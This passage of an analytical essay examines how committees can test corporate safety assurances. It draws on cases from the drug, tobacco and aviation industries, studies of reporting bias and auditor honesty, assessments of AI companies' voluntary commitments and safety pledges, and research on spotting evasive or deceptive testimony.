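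Grünenthal's files may show worse conduct. Before an Australian lawsuit came to trial, Medical Xpress (2012) reported on documents in which the company's lawyers repeatedly told it in 1961 that it had not adequately warned doctors and consumers. Those were allegations by one side. But even if Grünenthal suspected nothing until the end, it had no basis for saying that pregnant women could safely take the drug.

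### Tobacco: evidence in the companies' own files

On 4 January 1954 a group of American tobacco companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people, according to *TIRC Announced*, a note accompanying an archive copy. "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," the group wrote, in the text PBS reproduces. They said they put people's health above every other consideration in their business and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

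These sentences give a belief, an intention and a view about the burden of proof, but no comparison of how often smokers and non-smokers get lung cancer, which researchers were already trying to measure. By the late 1950s a study of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance had found that regular smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers.

The companies also had evidence of their own. In February 1953, eleven months before the Frank Statement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American cigarette companies and research institutes and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

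In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that its effect "far outweighs all other factors", as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* recounts. Tobacco companies kept disputing the dangers for decades, and as late as 1994 their chief executives denied before Congress that nicotine was addictive.

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. It presented 58 live witnesses, earlier testimony from 120 more and over 10,000 documents, according to a government summary reproduced by the Tompkins County Health Department. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that most of the companies had broken the racketeering laws. In a 1,742-page opinion, she found "overwhelming evidence" against them,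 California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported. She wrote that over more than fifty years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", and that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that they had falsely denied controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, according to the campaign group Clear The Air. She cleared Liggett, the smallest defendant.

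The companies argued in court that their pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them. That argument has some merit for the statement of belief in January 1954. One chemist's review at one company shows that at least one signatory had a reason for doubt on file when it signed, but it does not establish what the heads of fourteen companies and associations believed that month. The case against the companies is much stronger for later years, when they kept up their denial as evidence accumulated. Because they destroyed documents, a gap in the surviving files is weak evidence that they knew nothing.

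The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed more than 20 million premature American deaths since 1964 to smoking. Many of those people would have smoked whatever the companies said, so nobody can say how many of the deaths the assurances caused.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. A month later Boeing assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". On 10 March 2019 another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

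Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added because the larger engines of the MAX, and their position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explained the failure in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), its final report:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two, but MCAS used the reading from only one.
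2. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, and pushed the nose down.
3. If the pilots pulled the nose back up while the false reading continued, MCAS could push it down again.
4. To stop this, the pilots had to work out what was happening and cut the electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches.

The design was therefore safe only if pilots could do the last step in time. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a condition within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten, and found the result "catastrophic". The committee's source for this is a Boeing document from March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified. Boeing did not report the result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or to its customers, and was not required to. It also left most pilots unaware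 that MCAS existed, even though the design depended on their quick reaction.

Relying on one sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

The same Lion Air aircraft had come close to crashing the day before. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know they had been used. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times on their flight.

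Some commentators blamed the airlines and the pilots. There is evidence of poor maintenance at Lion Air, where a mechanic supplied photographs of a sensor repair that were actually of a different aircraft. The first officer of the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on Boeing 737s, but the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours and his first officer more than 4,200 hours. The Indonesian accident report lists incorrect assumptions about how crews respond to malfunctions as a contributing factor, though those assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. Sensors fail and airlines employ pilots of varying experience, so a claim that an airliner is safe has to account for both.

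The FAA's certification of the MAX in March 2017 was not fully independent confirmation of Boeing's view, because the FAA delegates much of this work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who check on its behalf that a design complies with the rules. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an existing system, the speed trim function. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not relay them to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design adequately.

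The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because their engineers know the aircraft best. But when a manufacturer's employee does the checking, the certificate and the manufacturer's assurance can contain the same mistake, so they are not independent evidence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a draft FAA survey in which 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry.

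The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its harsher phrases, such as "culture of concealment", are their judgement. Its account of the test pilot is harder to dismiss because it comes from one of Boeing's own documents. The committee received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. They may have been right, but if so, compliance is weaker evidence of safety than passengers would have supposed.

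### What someone could have asked beforehand

The warnings in the files look more obvious once we know how a case ended. This is a fair objection to blaming people for failing to predict a disaster, but a weaker one to asking for evidence, which doesn't require a prediction.

Kelsey is the clearest example because she made her request before she knew of any birth defects. She told the FDA interviewer that she and her colleagues had not necessarily been thinking of missing arms or legs. They knew that other drugs had harmed fetuses and newborn babies, and that women might take this one for months. That was reason enough to ask for records of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Such women could be found because the drug had been on sale in Europe since 1957. The drug could also have been tested on pregnant animals, although a clean result might have meant little if the animals absorbed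 it poorly.

In 1954 a congressional committee could have asked the tobacco companies for every internal review of the research on smoking and cancer, without knowing what the reviews said. Teague's review was then less than a year old. The companies might have resisted, but Congress can compel witnesses to produce documents. If the committee had asked the companies only whether they believed their cigarettes were harmful, it would have received the same answer they had already printed in the newspapers.

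The FAA could have asked Boeing to list each hazard it expected pilots to correct, the time it allowed them, and the tests supporting that time. The FAA could have asked this without knowing about MCAS, which Boeing had presented as part of an older system. By March 2016, a complete answer would have included the simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

An agency that asks every maker for data will sometimes delay a good product, a drawback that is easy to overlook when the product turns out to be dangerous. Merrell argued in 1961 that people could not kill themselves with thalidomide as they could with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, and Kelsey granted that there was "a grain of truth" in this. If thalidomide had been harmless in pregnancy, her requests for data would have kept a less deadly sleeping pill off the market for more than a year.

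### How often it happens

One case can refute a general claim, such as that no company would dispute a danger its own scientists took seriously, or that a certified airliner must be safe even if a sensor fails. A well-documented case also shows how an assurance came to be wrong and which record would have exposed it. Such cases cannot show how often assurances are wrong, because historians, courts and committees look into products that did harm. For example, Kelsey received an application for an enema, which she remembered as Lavema, along with the one for thalidomide. She said only that she "must have approved it". The enema went on sale, but nobody has written a history of whether its maker ran the right tests.

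To judge how often a skipped test leads to disaster, a reader of case histories also needs to know how often makers skipped tests on products that proved harmless. Suppose companies call 1,000 products safe, and 30 of them turn out to be dangerous. An investigator studies those 30 and finds that in 27 cases the maker had skipped an important test. If makers also skipped such a test for 388 of the 970 harmless products, then 27 of the 415 products with a skipped test were dangerous, or 6.5%. If they skipped it for just 97 of the harmless ones, the figure would be 22%.

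Case histories also over-represent harms that are easy to recognize. Thalidomide caused a rare and striking deformity, and two crashes of a new airliner within five months were bound to attract investigators. A drug that slightly raised the risk of a common illness might hurt more people without anyone examining the maker's files.

Even within a single case, investigators search the files for warnings about what went wrong. To judge how much the representative's 2016 concerns should have alarmed Boeing, one would also need to know how many similar concerns its employees raised about parts that have never failed.

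## Comparative studies: interested and independent findings side by side

Unlike case histories, which start from products that did harm, comparative studies take a whole group of products or companies, good and bad, and compare the interested party's account with someone else's. They can show how often the two accounts differ and by how much. Researchers have made these comparisons most thoroughly for medicines, and once, with an unusually strong design, for factory pollution. For AI, they have mostly compared companies' promises with what the companies publish about their own conduct.

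### Who paid for the trial

The simplest comparison sorts trials by who paid for them and counts how often each group favours the product. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that their results were much like those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a previous Cochrane review of 48 papers, which found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were more likely than others to report that the product worked and to conclude that the treatment was beneficial, and less likely to find harms.

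Food research shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Industry was the only sponsor of 16 of the 35 studies that tested an intervention. None of those 16 had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding had made no difference, the chance of all seven unfavourable results falling among those 19 would have been under 1%.

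The degree of industry funding may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded solely by industry and 80% of those funded partly by industry.

Because studies are not assigned to funders at random, counting results by funder cannot show why company-funded and independent findings differ. Companies may pay mostly for trials of products they already expect to do well, which would produce a gap even if everyone reported honestly. They may also choose an easy comparison, such as a rival drug at a low dose, or leave bad results unpublished.

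### The same trials in two records

Turner and colleagues got round this problem in 2008 by comparing two accounts of the same trials. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including the ones that went badly. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts:

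| In the journals | Trials the FDA judged positive | Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Article agrees with the FDA | 37 | 3 |
| Article presents the trial as positive | – | 11 |
| No article | 1 | 22 |
| All trials | 38 | 36 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs also appeared about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

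Using the FDA's data instead of the published data reduced the apparent effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) but by 41% for nefazodone, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Every fluoxetine trial had been published, so the 10% difference came from how the articles reported the results.

### Misleading without a false sentence

A company can create a gap between its findings and independent ones without publishing anything false. Suppose a company runs five trials of a pill. Each trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the pill works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Only one trial is positive, and the company publishes an accurate account of that trial alone.

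A reader who thinks the published success was the only trial will multiply his odds that the pill works by 8, raising his confidence from 50% to 89%. If he knew that the maker had run five trials and would publish one success if it had any, he would multiply his odds by only 2.4 and reach 71%, because a useless pill has a 41% chance of at least one success in five trials. If he read all five reports, including the four failures, his confidence would drop to about 2%.

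Companies can also mislead by what they leave out of an article. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's 74. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the trial's main measure with a secondary one. Five more had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective.

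Other failed trials appeared only in articles that pooled several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 32 of the 74 older trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 appeared in pooled articles. Only 12% of the pooled articles examined whether the drug beat a placebo, which was the original question. The makers could still have truthfully said that they had published these 23 trials.

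The gap has since narrowed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. By the researchers' count, journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The published effect exceeded the FDA's figure by 0.05 standard deviations (0.29 against 0.24), half the excess for the older drugs. In the interim, companies had faced new requirements to register their trials and report the results, which may explain the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison of one class of drugs cannot prove it.

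Much of the evidence could still go unpublished. The FDA had two positive and five negative trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, but only the positive ones appeared in journals.

These comparisons measure how well drugs seem to work, so the gap for side effects may be larger or smaller. They also don't show who was responsible for each missing article, since researchers may not bother to submit a dull result, or journals may reject it. Turner and colleagues note that the same bias seems to exist in the social and physical sciences, where there is often no product to sell.

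### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company picks and pays its own examiner comes from factory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that may pollute heavily must hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose half the plants in each region at random and changed the system for them in four ways:

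- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the experimenters had assigned at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a check.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

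The old system worked badly despite formal safeguards, including recertification every two years and a ban on auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Audits often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that auditors never took some of them. When the agency rechecked a sample of plants still under that system, it found that 29% of the audits had falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably arouse less suspicion than very low ones.

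Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell by 80%, from 29% of audits to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that were not paying them. A switch from dishonest to honest auditors therefore cannot explain the result.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Meanwhile, the auditors' readings had risen relative to the true level, so someone who saw only the audit reports could have mistaken more honest auditing for an increase in pollution.

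The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate effect.

### Commitments to the White House

Researchers have no equivalent experiment for AI companies, but they have checked some of the companies' promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, for example to have testers attack their models before release and to guard model weights against theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored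 all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results.)

A zero means the researchers found no adequate document, but the company may still have done the work. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly.

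Some of the points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies received full marks for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. By contrast, only Google and Inflection could show that they had given real power to their trust and safety teams.

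The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have published the same documents without them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas and drew on public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, giving each indicator whatever weight they thought right, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the July 2026 results overall and for two of the six areas.

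| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

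(One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score.)

"Safety frameworks" covers the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. "Current harms" covers benchmark results, user privacy, known incidents and military use, so it comes closer to measuring how safe the products are. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, but both did better on current harms than Meta, which has. The current harms grade still doesn't include a rate of harm per user, and one reviewer called the area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

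The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its index is therefore little help where only the company knows the facts. Some indicators also have no direct connection with how dangerous a product is. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

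Four companies appear in both sets of scores. Wang and colleagues rank them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and the index has the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams relied mainly on what the companies had chosen to publish.

### Pledges to pause

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail.

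Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals.

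Anthropic (2026) said that the capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer "make a strong argument that risks are low". But those tests could not show that the risks were high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting model weights against the most capable attackers, which it cited a RAND report as calling "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

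These reasons have some force, since a promise protects nobody if no company can keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi regrets that Anthropic has mostly given up hard commitments but thinks that withdrawing the pledge openly showed more integrity than silently breaking it later would have. The new policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. But one of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

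A promise to stop is informative only if the company would keep it when stopping requires a real sacrifice. Anthropic gave up little by making the pledge in 2023, because it concerned risks that its models did not yet pose. By 2026 the models had approached some of the thresholds, and Anthropic dropped the pledge. This is a reason to trust similar promises less, including Amodei's later one that Anthropic "would stop", although the company has since delayed a training run.

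A written policy can also change quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and 8 July, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy has to check first which version is in force.

### From drugs and factories to software

Of these studies, only the Gujarat experiment establishes cause and effect, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. Turner's comparison was not randomized, but it used two records of the same trials, so differences between the drugs cannot explain the gap. The sponsorship studies compare different trials, so they can show only a correlation. Most of the scores for AI companies have no independent record to compare with the companies' own.

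AI developers can report selectively, because they can run many evaluations and choose which to describe. The one-third exaggeration found for antidepressants is specific to those drugs, but the arithmetic of the five trials applies to any company that publishes only its successes. Nobody can yet measure any such exaggeration for AI, because no public body holds a complete file of developers' tests like the FDA's file on antidepressants. Unlike the doctors who read those journals, outsiders can run their own tests on a released model for far less than a drug trial costs, so a false claim about its ordinary behaviour is easier to expose. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

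The Gujarat result is harder to apply to AI. Pollution has units and a legal limit, and a second team could visit the same plant within a couple of weeks and take the same readings. Many of the dangers people fear from AI have no agreed measurement to repeat. A regulator would also need a fairly large pool of qualified assessors to assign them at random. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Still, an assessor who depends on a developer for fees has the same reason to please it as the Gujarat auditors had to please the plants. The index reports that some outside testers of AI models take developers' money.

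The threat of punishment probably mattered as well. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, so a bad audit gave the plant a reason to clean up. An accurate report on an AI model gives its developer a similar reason only if a regulator, a court or customers will act on it.

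## Experiments on questioning: which questions test a claim

Researchers needed years to compare drug companies' articles with a second set of records, the FDA's files. A legislative committee usually has a witness, a few hours and whatever documents it has collected. It can still learn more than the company's statement contains, because it can ask about what the company chose to leave out.

A heater maker can print "safe" on the box without saying how many of his heaters have caught fire in tests. If a member asks him for that number, he can give one, which somebody can later compare with the test log. He can also admit that the number is bad or that he doesn't know it, or he can decline to answer, which everyone in the room will see.

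The committee should ask "Have you tested the heater under laundry?" before it asks what happened, because it learns more from a refusal if it already knows that the maker has the answer. In Dye's model, makers with bad certificates could pass as untested, but a maker who has said yes to the first question can't do so by withholding the result. He may have a respectable reason for withholding it, such as a trade secret or a pending lawsuit, so the committee can offer to hear the result in private and see whether he still refuses.

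### Six questions for the heater's maker

Suppose the heater has been on sale for two years. The table lists six questions and how an evasive maker and an informative one would answer them.

| Question | Evasive answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly do you claim? | "Safety is our first priority, and we follow every applicable standard." | "At most one fire that spreads per 100,000 heaters a year in homes, including under laundry. We claim this for the first three years, not for ten." |
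| How do you know? | "We test rigorously." | "We ran 400 heaters under towels for 30 nights. We also have 200,000 in use, and know of three fires in two years." |
| What did you look for and not find? | "We have found no evidence of a fire risk." | "We looked for overheating under towels, and for switches that stick after three years' wear. We found neither in the final design. We have not tested duvets." |
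| What result would have stopped the release? | "We would never release an unsafe product." | "One fire in the towel trial. We wrote that into the test plan before we began. The first design failed, and we spent five months changing the switch." |
| Who outside the company has seen the data? | "We work closely with leading experts." | "A fire laboratory has the records of every trial, including the failed one. We paid it. It has not seen our complaints file." |
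| What happens if you are wrong? | "We take every incident extremely seriously." | "We would hear of most fires from insurers within two months. We can contact the 70% of buyers who registered, and we would pay for the damage." |

The evasive maker answers the first question by describing an intention and a process, and doesn't mention fires. The informative maker gives a rate and reveals that he will not vouch for the heater after three years, which would matter to a buyer who expects to keep it for ten.

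The committee can calculate the fire rate from his answer to the second question. Three fires among 200,000 heaters over two years is a rate of 0.75 per 100,000 heaters a year, just within his limit. Two more fires that he never heard about would raise the rate to 1.25 and refute the claim. The sixth question therefore also tests the second answer, because a maker who cannot explain how he would learn of a fire has no reason to trust his count.

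The third question is meant to find out how hard the maker looked for hazards, which the evasive answer doesn't show. The informative maker names the hazards he looked for and one he left out, duvets, so a member can ask him why.

The fourth question is about whether the heater could have failed the test. If it couldn't, its release is no evidence that it did well. The date of the test plan also matters, because a maker who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that his heater meets. The evasive maker's answer to the fifth question may be true, but his experts could have seen anything from the full test log to a slide presentation.

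The informative maker has not shown that his heater is safe. The committee may even trust the heater less after hearing about the failed design and the untested duvets, and the evasive maker may sell a better one. A dishonest maker could also invent specific answers, but that is harder than saying safety is his first priority, because to get away with it he would need a test plan with the right date, a laboratory willing to back him up and engineers who keep quiet.

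### Why listeners miss a dodge

A precise question does little good if nobody notices that the witness has answered a different one. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) tested how often people notice. In the first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate online. Some viewers heard the moderator ask a speaker about universal health care, and others heard a question about illegal drug use. The speaker gave the same answer about health care in both cases. Viewers then tried to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four.

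Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% picked the right question when the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did when he had dodged it. Guessing would have given 25%. Many who got it wrong thought the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was clear, since 94% of a separate group who read it on paper matched it to the health care question.

Viewers were more likely to remember the question when they were listening for a dodge. Among those told to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered the drugs question after the dodge, compared with 25% of those told to consider whether they liked the speakers. In another experiment, with 288 viewers, keeping the question on the screen during the answer raised the share who remembered it from 39% to 88%. These gains may overstate how many more people noticed the dodge, because Rogers and Norton measured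 memory of the question, and people remember a question better if they can see it or expect to be asked about it.

In a third experiment, viewers also rated the speaker higher when he dodged a question fluently than when he answered it hesitantly. They scored him from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and ability. He averaged 3.31 when he answered the question fluently and 3.24 when he dodged it fluently, a difference small enough to be chance. When he answered it with pauses and "um"s, he averaged only 2.78. An engineer who hesitates while she recalls the right figure may therefore make a worse impression than a spokesman who talks smoothly about something else.

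To work, a dodge has to stay close to the subject of the question. When the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker talked about health care, 70% of listeners remembered the question and the speaker's rating fell to 2.75. A heater maker that wants to avoid saying how many of its heaters caught fire would therefore be more likely to succeed by saying how many it tested than by changing the subject.

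All these people were onlookers. A committee member who wrote the question and wants the answer may be harder to fool, though Rogers and Norton point out that taking part in a conversation also takes attention. Either way, a committee loses little by displaying each question while the witness speaks and having a clerk note whether the reply contained the number, date or document requested.

### Watching the witness's face

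Members probably can't judge reliably from a witness's manner whether he is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

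The average judge believes 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. A member who was 80% sure that a witness was honest, and found him believable after watching him, should become only 82% sure.

People who saw the speaker without hearing him did no better than chance. They did better with a written transcript, about as well as with sound and picture together. A member who misses the hearing and reads the record can probably judge the testimony almost as well as one who attended.

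Police officers, judges, auditors and other professionals were no more accurate than other people who judged the same statements. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports on an analysis in which the same two researchers looked for unusually accurate individuals. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the top score would have been if everyone had guessed.

Company witnesses are likely to be harder to judge than most speakers in these studies. They have time to prepare, and Bond and DePaulo found that prepared lies were harder to tell from truths than unprepared ones. They also badly want the committee to believe them. Judges called fewer statements true in studies where speakers had a strong motive to be believed, so an honest witness with a lot at stake may seem dishonest. However, in experiments that varied the motive directly, a stronger motive also made lies slightly easier to spot.

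### Asking first and showing the evidence later

Most of that research left out evidence from another source, which a committee often has. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) reports experiments on how questioners can use such evidence.

She and her colleagues first tested whether experienced questioners do well when they can ask whatever they like. Thirty police officers, who averaged nearly 22 years of service, questioned students who either had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers judged 56.7% of them correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. Their accuracy was the same when they watched a colleague's interrogation on video.

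In the second experiment, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Others went to the same shop and touched the briefcase for an innocent reason. The questioner had witness statements that put the suspect in the shop and fingerprints from the briefcase, both of which were accurate for both groups. He revealed this evidence at the beginning of some interrogations and at the end of others. Other students then watched the recordings and judged 42.9% of the suspects correctly when the evidence was revealed early and 61.7% when it was revealed late.

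A thief who hears about the fingerprints at the start can invent a harmless reason for touching the briefcase. If he does not know about them, he tends to leave the briefcase out of his story or deny that he was in the shop. An innocent person usually mentions both the shop and the briefcase, because he sees no reason not to. So when the questioner reveals the fingerprints, they contradict the thief's account more often than the innocent person's.

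Hartwig and her colleagues then trained some of a group of 82 police trainees to use evidence in this way. Those with the training judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for those without it. The advantage may not be as large elsewhere. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) confirms that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do, and that they do so more often when the questioner reveals it late or bit by bit than early. But the review also found signs that small studies were distorting some of the averages, and it advises considerable caution about the size of the effects.

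A committee could use the same method on the heater's maker. Suppose a former employee has given the committee a laboratory memo recording two fires under towels. If the chairman begins by reading out the memo, the maker can reply that engineers had left the guards off those two heaters, and nobody will know whether he has just made that up. The chairman should first ask whether any heater has ever caught fire in a test, whether every heater tested had its guard on, and who would have recorded an exception. If the maker says that none caught fire, the memo contradicts him. If he describes the two fires and the missing guards himself, his explanation is more credible because he gave it without knowing what the committee had.

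The students who played suspects knew what they had done, but a company executive may contradict a memo because he has never seen it. The committee then cannot rely on his account of the tests, but it has not shown that he lied, so the chairman should let him explain. The company's lawyers will have prepared him for the documents it handed over, so surprise works better with papers from former employees, suppliers or regulators. A committee with no papers can still get specific answers on the record, which others can check when the papers come out.

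Questioning tests a company's claim mainly by getting a witness to commit to specific details and comparing them with documents that existed before he spoke, while his face and voice add very little.

### A sincere witness who is wrong

All these methods are meant to catch people who say what they do not believe. Hartwig uses a definition of deception that excludes anyone who gives false information by mistake. An engineer from the firm that tested its heaters only in a bare room would pass every test of honesty. His answers would match the company's documents, because the people who wrote them made the same mistake.

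The committee can still expose the mistake by asking the engineer about his work, but not by asking what he believes. If asked what he looked for, he will truthfully describe the bare room, and a member who knows that people dry towels on heaters can then ask about towels. If no one on the committee thinks of towels, the engineer won't mention them either, because the danger has never occurred to him. The doctors who thought the FDA was obstructing thalidomide changed their minds when someone asked about pregnancy, although nobody had accused them of lying. It therefore helps to include someone who knows how the product is used or how similar ones have failed, such as a fire officer for heaters.

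### What committees learn from witnesses

Public hearings are arguably a bad place for careful questioning. Each member has only a few minutes and may prefer to spend them on a speech for the cameras. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, describes a hearing on AI at which members of the US House of Representatives asked some excellent questions but left witnesses too little time to answer several of them. Lawyers also advise witnesses to say as little as possible, because a plaintiff may later quote their testimony in court.

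A committee can avoid some of these problems by sending its questions in writing weeks ahead and using the hearing for the ones the company answered badly. Evasions are easier to spot when staff can compare each written reply with its question. Lawyers will edit the replies, but their edits can be informative. If they let the company claim a fire rate for "normal use" but strike out "under laundry", the committee learns which part of the claim the company will not defend.

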